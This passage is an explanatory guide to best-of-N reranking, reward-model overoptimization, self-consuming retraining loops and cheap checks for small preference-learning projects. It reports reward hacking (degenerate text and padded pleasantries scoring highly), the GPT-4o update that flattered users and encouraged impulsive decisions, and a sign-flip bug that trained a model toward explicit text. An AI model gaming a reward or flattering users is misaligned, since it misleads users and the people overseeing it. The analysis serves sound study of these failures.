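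A small project can train and run an ensemble of heads on one frozen body with little compute. But all the heads depend on the same features, so they probably share more errors than networks with different bodies would.

### Caution towards unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues' method, caution, lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. It trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers inside one layer of the reward model. The predictor trains on ordinary responses from the base model, so its error is larger on unusual text than on typical text. When ranking candidates, caution subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each score. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring.

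They tested caution on reasoning problems with definite answers, using Llama 3.2 3B as the base model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with each method's best result at any N in brackets:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
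| Familiarity alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where the reward model alone lost 7.7 percentage points between its best N and N = 512. It also helped on the other two sets, although Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret, because on two of the three sets, choosing responses by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly there, and much of caution's benefit may have come from reducing its influence. A weak penalty did little on GSM8K. In a separate set of runs, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without a penalty, 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2, and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

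Familiarity is probably a better sign of quality in mathematics than in prose. A strange solution to a school problem is usually wrong, but the most typical poem is often dull. Nobody in this study judged prose. A penalty on unfamiliar text also doesn't correct for flaws that are common in the base model's writing. If the base model often writes long notes and the labelers favored them, a long note will look familiar and keep its inflated score.

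## What changes when selected responses retrain the model

Reranking doesn't change the base model, so an operator can get the original output back by switching off the scoring network. If the operator fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, or trains it by reinforcement learning against the score, the effect of the selection stays in the weights, and the next round of selection starts from the changed model.

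### How rounds compound

Suppose a program fine-tunes the model on the responses that best-of-N selects, and the model learns to imitate them perfectly. Assume also that scores are continuous and the scoring network never changes.

If F is the chance that one response from the original model scores no higher than a given value, the chance for the best of N is Fᴺ, as shown earlier. If the retrained model imitates these winners perfectly, Fᴺ is also the chance for a single response from it. The second round draws N responses from the retrained model, so the chance for the best of them is (Fᴺ)ᴺ = F^(N²). After k rounds the exponent is Nᵏ, so one response from the resulting model is distributed like the best of Nᵏ responses from the original model.

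Three rounds of best-of-4 equal one best-of-64, although they need only 12 candidates per prompt. The table applies this to the earlier example in which 1% of the original responses had a flaw that gave them the highest scores:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent N | KL divergence from the original model, in nats | Flawed responses | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
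| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 92% | −0.71 |

Quality peaks after two rounds, and after four the model is worse than the original. But if the operator compares each model only with the one before it, every round's change looks as small as the first. The divergence between consecutive models is always 0.64 nats, and the newer model's response gets the higher score 80% of the time. To see the total change, the operator has to keep a copy of the original model and compare with that.

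Much the same happens when people's own picks, rather than a scoring network's, become the training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favorite, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. If people choose by Luce's rule from very many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies a response's probability by exp(score), up to a constant factor, where the score is the value people place on the response. After t rounds the factor is exp(t × score), which gives the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good answer, scored −1, 0 and 1, the good answer's share rises from 10% to 28% after one round, 77% after three and 96%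 after five.

A KL penalty should measure divergence from the original model, so that every round has the same target and further rounds only bring the model closer to it. If each round instead maximizes the score minus β times the divergence from the previous round's model, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β/k, so the steering keeps getting stronger.

### Imitation errors and lost variety

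Real training uses a limited number of winners. If 1% of a model's responses are of some useful kind that the scorer neither favors nor penalizes, a set of 200 winners will include none of that kind 13% of the time. The retrained model will then probably write that kind less often, which makes the next set of winners even more likely to lack it. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models retrained only on their own output, without selection, degraded badly.

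Selection itself also reduces the variety of responses. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(score) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance shrinks to zero. If scores initially follow a bell curve and the retrained model imitates the selected responses perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to about 0.70, then 0.54, then 0.45. The gain in average score also shrinks each round. In the end only the responses with the highest score remain, in their original proportions if several are tied.

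They illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. A second experiment used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely. This score was not designed to favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so their shares of the output drifted further apart with every round, reducing its variety.

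Adding original data to each round limits the drift. Let f be the share of the training data that consists of selected responses, each picked from K candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if f is below 1/K, the divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

ln[(1 − f) / (1 − fK)],

however many rounds follow. With K = 4 and f = 1/6, the limit is 0.92 nats, and no response can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was. The flaw that started at 1% would settle at about 2.3% under repeated best-of-4 selection. If half of the training data were winners, it would settle at about 46%, so adding some original text isn't enough by itself. The proportion matters, and it has to rise with K. In the confidence experiment, a mixture with one third selected images kept the classes roughly even while the average score still rose.

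### When people's preferences move too

These results assume that people keep wanting the same thing. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. They prove that when retraining uses no original data, the model and its users can converge on a single kind of output, and that which kind depends on the starting point.

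The main experiment again used CIFAR-10, with simulated users who at first cared only about airplanes. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users started with a preference for cats, the model shifted towards cats instead. When 90% of the images in every round were real, the classes stayed close to even with either initial preference.

The experiment is better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and changing that rate affected how fast they drifted but not the lock-in. The theorem doesn't explain the stable runs. It guarantees a single stable outcome only when selected data make up a small enough share, which at the experiment's settings means less than one image in ten billion, but the runs were stable with one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge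 that their constants are worst-case. They also tested GPT-2 with news stories in four topics, but a topic is a much coarser property than the quality of a paragraph.

Choosing which original data to add can help more than adding a larger amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When an even mixture of real images made up half of the training data, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When the mixture was weighted towards the threatened classes, they stayed at 8.4% to 11.3%, even though real images made up only a third of the data. A text project could do the same by adding examples of the kinds of response that are disappearing.

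Selecting with several different reward functions may be another remedy, besides original data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that it can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mixture. Suppose 70% of the picks come from people who always want detail and 30% from people who always want brevity, and every set of candidates includes both detailed and short responses. Then 30% of the training data will be short responses in every round, whereas best-of-N with a single scorer would eliminate them.

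Letting strangers vote also allows malicious votes to influence retraining. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), malicious selections steered an image generator away from what its users preferred, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent this.

### SuperHF: training on the winners with a penalty

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of loop as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, using LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes about 16 responses, a reward model picks the best, and the language model is trained for one step on that response. The process then repeats with the updated model. Because each round is a single small step, it changes the model much less than the perfect imitation in the derivation.

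The training loss has two parts:

KL(winners‖new model) + β × KL(original model‖new model).

The second part is a penalty that grows when the new model stops writing things that the original would write. The sum of the two parts is smallest when the new model's output is a mixture of 1 part winners to β parts original output, so the penalty has the same effect as mixing original output into the training data. At β = 0.35, one of the values tested, that mixture is 74% winners and 26% original output.

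Without the penalty, the model reached the highest reward, but its responses to different prompts became very similar. Mukobi and colleagues measured this similarity with METEOR, a score for overlap between texts that researchers normally use to judge translations. With β = 0.35, the reward leveled off slightly lower, and the responses were hardly more or less similar than the original LLaMA's. The habits they saw in collapsed models included needless apologies, platitudes added to every answer and false claims to work in a large technology company's support team.

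Across many training settings, 85.4% of SuperHF runs raised the reward, compared with 15.0% of runs using PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. The team spent months tuning PPO, which Gwern Branwen had also found unstable in his music project. A SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run. When the two methods started from a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions, both scored higher than best-of-16, and SuperHF scored highest.

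Those scores came from a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the first. The two usually gave the same response similar scores, so they probably shared their mistakes, which makes the second a weaker check on the first. GPT-4, a more independent judge, ranked the SuperHF model that started from the instruction-trained model first among eight models overall, but it ranked both PPO models and the SuperHF model that started from plain LLaMA well below the simpler baselines. In direct comparison, it also preferred a model fine-tuned just once on responses that people had chosen over the top-ranked SuperHF model. No people judged the responses, so the experiment is better evidence that the training is stable than that it produces responses people want.

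### No penalty, and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that scored how positive a story continuation was. In the samples they print, the model continued every opening with the same nonsense, including the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave this text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

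In a second run, the model was rewarded for keeping its output varied. The output became more varied but was still nonsense, so rewarding variety does not replace keeping the model close to ordinary text.

Reranking would almost never return such a text. If each of 24 tokens had a 1-in-1,000 chance under the original model, the whole string would come up about once in 10⁷² draws. Training can lead the model to produce it because each small step makes the next one more likely.

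Another of their programming errors had a worse result: it reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations that people would have rated lowest. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently canceled out for the penalty, so it still kept the text natural while training favored low scores. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest giving labelers a way to halt training, similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line.

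The same sign error in a reranker would make it return the worst candidate instead of the best. If the base model writes explicit text once in 1,000 draws, a reranker that picks the worst of four returns it 0.4% of the time. Training the model for five rounds on the worst of four would raise that share to 64% under the derivation's assumptions. Correcting the sign would fix the reranker but would not repair the retrained model's weights.

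### Why the scorer goes stale

A scoring network trained on the old model's responses becomes less accurate on the new model's, even if people's preferences stay the same. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because training removes many of the differences the scorer could recognize and leaves candidates that differ mostly in ways it can't judge. If quality and score follow bell curves, as before, a scorer that ranks 70% of random pairs from the old model correctly will rank only about 65% of the new model's pairs correctly after one round of perfect training on best-of-4 winners. The figure falls to about 62% after two rounds and about 60% after three, even though the scorer would still give any particular response the same score.

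The new model may also write things that the labelers never compared, so Ziegler and colleagues collected choices during training. They retrained the scorer 19 times on all the choices collected so far, each time starting again from the original language model with a new last layer. They collected three quarters of the additional labels in the first half of training. Some comparisons contained two responses from the original model and two from the current one. The researchers used these to measure progress, and also to train the scorer on how the new kind of text compared with the old.

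The team kept the scorer and the language model as separate networks. Sharing one network might have helped the scorer keep up with the language model, but the scorer had at most 60,000 labels to learn from, while the language model trained on 2 million responses. The team couldn't balance training for the two without overfitting the scorer.

Fresh labels help when the scorer is wrong about something that people can judge. They made no difference for simple changes of style, but for news summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with fresh labels 65% of the time. The size of this advantage is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs and the team lacked the resources to repeat them.

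New labels can't correct a mistake that the labelers make. The summarizer that copied whole sentences had fresh labels throughout its training, and these rewarded the copying. New labels also come too late once the model has collapsed, because a choice between four nearly identical responses provides almost no information. Collecting each batch before the model has changed much avoids this, and including some of the original model's responses lets labelers still choose older alternatives.

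### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large company can make the same mistakes even after far more testing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

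OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

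A small change in the weight given to ratings can make training favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the ratings add 2 before weighting. With a weight of 0.4 on the ratings, flattery loses 0.2 points overall. With a weight of 0.6, it gains 0.2, and each training step then makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the ones it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded, so it could not easily reveal that the feedback was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive results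 from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can like a flattering answer at first but be worse off a week later for having followed it. Neither account reports repeating the same training without the thumbs signal, so the estimate of how much that signal contributed is still the company's own early judgement.

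By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. But the new behavior was in the weights, so on Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

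## One-person and student projects: results, failures and checks

Gwern Branwen, the independent researcher who doubts that scoring networks learn a consistent scale, spent three months trying to use his own choices to improve computer-written folk tunes. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the project and includes his code, his ratings and a blind test with an unfavorable result.

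He started in November 2019 with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters by the count then in use), which he had fine-tuned on Irish tunes in ABC notation, a format for writing melodies as letters and numbers. He ran the code OpenAI released with Ziegler and colleagues' paper, but on two consumer graphics cards instead of eight data-center ones. He tried poems first but gave up after a few rounds because they took too long to judge and were each bad in a different way.

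### Twenty-three rounds of folk tunes

In each round, Branwen trained the scorer on all the choices so far, then used PPO to train the tune-writing model against it. A script collected tunes from the run and played him about ten seconds of each, in pairs. He could judge about 200 pairs in an hour before he needed a break. He couldn't do anything else at the same time, because even a little reading made him forget the first tune.

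After about 23 rounds, Branwen had made 7,429 labels by hand, which took more than 40 hours. He compared somewhat fewer pairs than that, because he entered each tie as two labels. The script added 18,079 more labels automatically, or 71% of the total. It marked a tune as the loser if the software couldn't turn it into sound or if it contained a pattern from his list of bad repetitions.

The training runs kept collapsing. Early ones lasted about 3,000 steps and later ones up to 9,000, which took a day or more of computing. By the end of a run, the model was writing tunes that had plausible titles but just repeated one note or a short figure. Each time Branwen added the new patterns to his list, the next run collapsed into a different one. He had loosened OpenAI's KL penalty by raising its target from 6 to 25 nats, so he tried tightening it again. The run stayed steady for longer but then collapsed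 all at once.

Branwen stopped the last run at about 7,000 steps, before he expected it to collapse, and compared the resulting model's tunes with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The script hid which model had written each tune, randomized the order and played 20 seconds of each. He preferred the tuned model in 93 of 210 comparisons. The essay gives this as 46%, but it is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 51%.

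So by his own taste, the training improved the tunes only slightly, if at all. The test doesn't show that they got worse, because the interval includes 50% and the two models used different sampling settings. The tuned model sampled at a temperature of 0.95, while the original drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Removing the spaces from the training tunes, a much simpler change, had improved the output immediately.

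### Separating the causes

Reranking never updates the language model, so PPO's instability is not evidence against it. Branwen cut the PPO batch from 512 responses to 18 to fit the training into memory, which made the average over a batch about five times as noisy.

A weak scorer harms both reranking and PPO, and Branwen suspects that his scorer was the root cause. He describes its performance as poor but gives no accuracy on held-out choices. Reranking would have been a good way to test it: he could have scored a few thousand tunes from the original model and compared the best of every 16 with random ones in a blind test. A win for the top-scored tunes would have shown that the scorer was useful and PPO had failed to make use of it, while any other result would have made more PPO runs pointless. Listening to the top 20 tunes would also have revealed several of the scorer's mistakes, whereas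 each PPO run took up to a day and usually revealed one.

The choices carried little information. In OpenAI's story task, the competing continuations shared a 64-token opening and were 24 tokens long. Branwen's tunes shared only 2 tokens and ran to 256, so each pair differed in almost everything. He compares this to running an experiment on random people instead of identical twins. He also judged only the first ten seconds, reasoning that a tune that starts badly rarely recovers, so his labels couldn't record when a tune started well but became repetitive later.

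Branwen was the only rater, which is reasonable for a project about his own taste. But his script used each tune in only one pair per session, so he had no repeated pairs to show how consistent he was.

The automatic labels may have done more damage. Branwen worries that they trained the scorer to recognize broken notation instead of good music. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this, because a scorer that was right on 95% of the script's pairs and guessed on all of Branwen's would still have scored 82%.

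The printed script also has a bug. It should record a tie when both tunes in a pair are broken, but it checks for this only after checking each tune separately. If the first tune is broken, the script records a win for the second without checking further, so the second tune wins even when both are broken.

If broken tunes occurred independently and at a steady rate, about 30% of the script's labels came from such pairs. The share would be higher if the broken tunes came in clusters, as they would from collapsed runs. Because the script shuffled the tunes, these labels were random and favored no particular kind of tune. They probably added noise and gave the network thousands of meaningless results to memorize.

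Another fault was a rule in OpenAI's code that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text without a period in the expected place. The rule was meant to keep story continuations to whole sentences, but ABC tunes rarely contain periods, so nearly every tune got −1 and PPO had nothing to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues mention the rule in their paper, but Branwen didn't notice what it meant for music until he reread the paper. He then removed the rule, so it delayed him but doesn't explain the final result. In a reranker, the same rule would have made almost all the candidates tie, and the system would have returned one at random.

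Branwen suggested several remedies that he did not test. One is to train the scorer first on artificial comparisons in which real tunes always beat generated ones. These are easy to produce in large numbers, but they could repeat the problem with the automatic labels, because telling real tunes from generated ones is a different task from telling good tunes from mediocre ones. Another remedy is to drop PPO and edit a tune directly to raise its score. This removes the unstable step but optimizes even more strongly for the same scorer's ratings. Branwen expected direct editing to expose the scorer's mistakes too, but many at a time, so that he could label them sooner.

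### MusicRL, with forty times as many choices

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind with 300,000 choices, which would take one person 1,500 hours at Branwen's pace. Users of a public demo typed a description, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. They had no instructions about what to listen for.

Even so, the scorer predicted only 60% of held-out choices. When the team judged 156 of the pairs, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% agreement for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. With choices this noisy, the scorer may be better than the 60% suggests. If people share one underlying preference but each makes independent mistakes, equally often on every pair, then two people who agree 60% of the time each follow the shared preference about 72% of the time. A scorer that agrees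 with them 60% of the time also follows it about 72% of the time.

Cideron and colleagues used this scorer for reinforcement learning, and experienced listeners preferred the resulting model's music to the original's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. Stopping training early helped, and they chose the version from step 2,000 after looking at the scores and listening to the music. They believe that overoptimization on this scorer sets in within 2,000 steps.

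The team also had a far stronger music model and more computing power than Branwen, so comparing the two projects doesn't show the effect of the number of labels alone. In early tests, a scorer trained from scratch did no better than chance, so the team initialized it with the music model's weights. Scorers that received only 3 to 5 seconds of each clip were right 56% of the time, so part of what listeners responded to came later. Branwen's ten-second limit may have excluded some of the same information.

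### Two Stanford student projects

Before their experiments with LLaMA, Mukobi and colleagues tried SuperHF in a report for a Stanford course. They used a language model with 1 billion parameters, one professional graphics card and a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had already trained, so they needed no labels of their own. In each of 2,000 rounds, they fine-tuned the model on the best of 32 responses to one prompt. They added the penalty for moving away from the original model only in the later work.

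The average reward rose throughout training. Separate tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all got worse:

| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.638 |
| After SuperHF | 0.559 | 0.705 | 0.534 |
| After PPO | 0.576 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

Only harmlessness improved over the model before training, although the report credits PPO with improvements. The PPO runs hardly raised the reward, and many ended in repeated fragments such as "useruseruser".

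The SuperHF model's responses show that the scorer rewarded pleasantries. When asked how tourists pay in countries with other currencies, the model gave one unhelpful sentence and then a long string of thanks, good wishes and smileys. The students also tested a question about how to make a friend's fridge stink. One student's sensible refusal scored 0.361, while the trained model's refusal, padded with farewells, scored 0.525. A reranker with the same scorer would also choose the padded response if the base model wrote one, but it probably seldom did before training.

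In the second report, *Minimum Generative Pre-trained Transformer with Human Feedback*, Li rebuilt the whole RLHF process around GPT-2 Medium on a single graphics card. Li trained the scorer on half of Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 human choices, and it reached an accuracy of 67.8%. Its loss on new choices rose from the second pass onwards, so Li made only one pass.

Training 53 million of the scorer's 406 million weights gave 66.9% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for training them all. But training the same 53 million with a different batch size gave only 63.0%, so the advantage may be partly luck. A scorer based on the much larger GPT-2 XL reached only 68.6%.

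In Li's test, ChatGPT preferred the PPO model's answers to those of the model before PPO on 136 of 153 prompts. That margin is far too large to be chance, but it reflects only ChatGPT's preferences, since no person judged the answers. In one printed example, the PPO model's answer about places to visit in China is several times as long as the other model's and lists the Great Wall twice. Lambert reprints a standard prompt that tells language models acting as judges to ignore the length and order of the answers, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that they will. Thirty or so human comparisons between answers of similar length would have made Li's result much more convincing.

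### A small set-up today

Reranking lets a small project avoid the hardest part of this work, which is training the language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tests a set-up that one person could copy. The base model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes eight responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. The scorer is a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and the choices used to train it arrive in batches of 50.

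At two bytes per weight, the first model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and the second needs 4 to 5, so both fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer card if the responses are short. Training the head is quick because the body stays frozen.

A project along these lines would go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred prompts of the kind the system will receive, and set 50 aside for testing.
2. Generate eight responses to each of the others and check that some are good enough to return.
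3. Label about 200 pairs and check how often a downloaded reward model agrees with the choices.
4. If it agrees too rarely, label more pairs and train a head.
5. Return the best of 4 to 16 responses.

The scorer in step 3 can be small. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that models with 400 million parameters were competitive with ones more than 175 times as large on reasoning and safety. But the small models were specialized, and different subjects needed different training methods, so such a model may not suit a project about prose style.

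For step 4, freezing the network's body is a reasonable default when there are few labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) cites earlier studies in which retraining only the last layer on a smaller dataset made networks more robust.

The head can also help choose which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* subtracts the size of each pair's predicted score gap from the gap's margin of error, then labels the pair with the highest result. A gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5 gives 0.3, so the winner is still in doubt. A gap of 2 with a margin of 1 gives −1, so the pair doesn't need a label. This method led to better picks from the eight responses than random labeling and four other methods, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The choices came from Anthropic's collection and two reward models scored the picks, so the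 method is still untested on one person's taste.

An even smaller scorer can reuse the numbers the base model computes as it writes. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the outputs of all the model's layers to compute a score and a weight for each token. The response's score is the weighted average of its token scores. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the scorer has only about 180,000 trainable parameters.

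On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the model was right 39.0% of the time with one response. When Guo and colleagues' scorer chose the best of 4, 16 or 64 responses, accuracy was 49.8%, 54.6% and 53.6%. A reward model of about 7.5 billion parameters reached 43.8%, 48.4% and 48.8%. But the scorer was trained on 48,000 solutions marked right or wrong, not on human choices. A language model's internal state may show whether it is sure of an answer without showing whether a particular person will like a paragraph. The scorer also works only with the model it was trained on.

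### Hours of labeling and expected gains

Labeling takes more of a person's time than any other step. Branwen could label 200 pairs an hour because he heard only 20 seconds of music per pair. Two notes of 150 tokens each total about 225 words and take about a minute to read, so 50 pairs an hour is more realistic for text.

| Choices | Hours at 200 an hour | Hours at 50 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
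| 300 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 60 |

Academic experiments often use more choices than this because simulated ones cost nothing. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trained a Gemma-based scorer on 10,000 simulated choices between film reviews and held out another 2,000 for testing. The 10,000 figure was convenient for that team and isn't a minimum.

A modest scorer can still make a noticeable difference. If score and quality follow bell curves, as in the earlier estimates, the selected response is better than a single draw this often:

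| Scorer's accuracy on pairs | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| 70% | 67% | 73% | 78% |

A person's judgements also contain errors, so they will show a smaller advantage than the true one. If someone picks the better response 75% of the time, a true win rate of 73% will look like about 62%.

### How large a blind test must be

A blind test therefore has to be able to detect a win rate of around 60%. For a true win rate p, the number of comparisons needed is

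n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Branwen's 210 comparisons were enough to detect a 60% preference for the tuned model, if there had been one. For written notes, 194 comparisons take about four hours at 50 an hour. The reranker passes if it wins about 111 or more of them.

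The tester should compare the reranker's choice with a new response from the base model. If the tester uses the first of the eight candidates instead, the two responses will be identical one time in eight. The tester should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good can mistake luck for success. With only 50 test prompts, making 194 comparisons takes about four per prompt. Results on the same prompt tend to agree, so 194 different prompts would be better.

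### Checks and the failures they catch

Most of the failures in these projects would have shown up in cheap checks:

| Check | Failure it catches | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score a few known good and bad responses before each run | A leftover rule or a reversed sign | Tunes without periods all getting −1 |
| Keep a fixed set of test prompts out of labeling and training | A score that improves while other qualities decline | SuperHF's falling helpfulness |
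| Compare with the unranked model in a blind test | A higher score without better output | Branwen's 93 wins in 210 |
| Read the 20 highest-scored responses | Text that the scorer overrates | Farewells and smileys |
| Track length and repetition | Gradual drift that is hard to notice in single responses | Repeated notes |
| Have a second person judge 100 pairs | One rater's habits passing for general quality | MusicRL's 60% agreement |
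| Save every version of the scorer, with its labels and settings | A bad update that nobody can undo or explain | Branwen's collapsed runs |

Repetition is easy to measure because repetitive text compresses to a much smaller size. Branwen considered using this to reject bad tunes but never did. His list of more than a hundred patterns could catch only repetitions he had already seen. The owner of a reranker can add compressed size to the earlier comparison of selected and random responses.

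Any script that assigns labels should have its own test. Each tune was either good or broken, so there were only four kinds of ordered pair, and running one of each would have exposed the bug in Branwen's script. Measuring accuracy separately on hand-made and automatic labels would have shown whether the scorer had learned anything about music.

A second rater matters less if the project's owner is its only user. Disagreement between the two may then just be a difference in taste, and the owner will learn more by judging some old pairs again.

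In a reranking project, saved versions are mostly useful for the scorer and the labels, since the base model doesn't change. If the output starts to look odd, the owner can rerun the fixed prompts with an earlier scorer.

### Realistic harms, and what users or tools change

The most likely harm from a private reranker on a small fixed model is weeks of wasted work. The next most likely is a false conclusion, when the owner trusts a rising score or a language model's evaluation. An owner who tends to pick agreeable answers will also get more agreement, with nobody else there to notice. This does little damage in folk tunes or notes to neighbors, but it can do real damage in answers about health or money.

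Dangerous output is less of a concern here than with a retrained model. Picking one of N responses can make any given response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model writes something harmful once in 10,000 responses, best-of-8 returns something harmful at most once in 1,250, and the owner will usually read it before anyone acts on it.

The same rate matters more once a project has users. A service that returns 10,000 responses a day could return eight harmful ones, none of which its owner will have read. The users may also want different things from the person who labeled the pairs. The owner is also tempted to replace careful choices with clicks or conversation length, which at Chai and OpenAI rewarded engagement and probably flattery. An owner who labels real conversations is reading other people's private messages and needs permission. A service with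 users therefore needs a second rater, a way to report bad responses and a quick way to switch back to the unranked model.

When a model can use tools, its responses can include actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. If the program carries out these actions while it generates the candidates, best-of-8 may send eight emails before the scorer has compared anything. The program has to generate eight plans first, or run the candidates in a sealed copy of the system, and then carry out only the chosen one on the real system.

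The score also shouldn't determine which actions are allowed, because the scorer was trained on which responses people liked to read, and a plan that reads well can still delete the wrong folder. Any action that can't be undone should be subject to fixed rules and require a person's confirmation, however high the plan's score. The owner should also choose N by average quality instead of win rate, since the harm from one destructive action can outweigh the gains from many slightly better plans.
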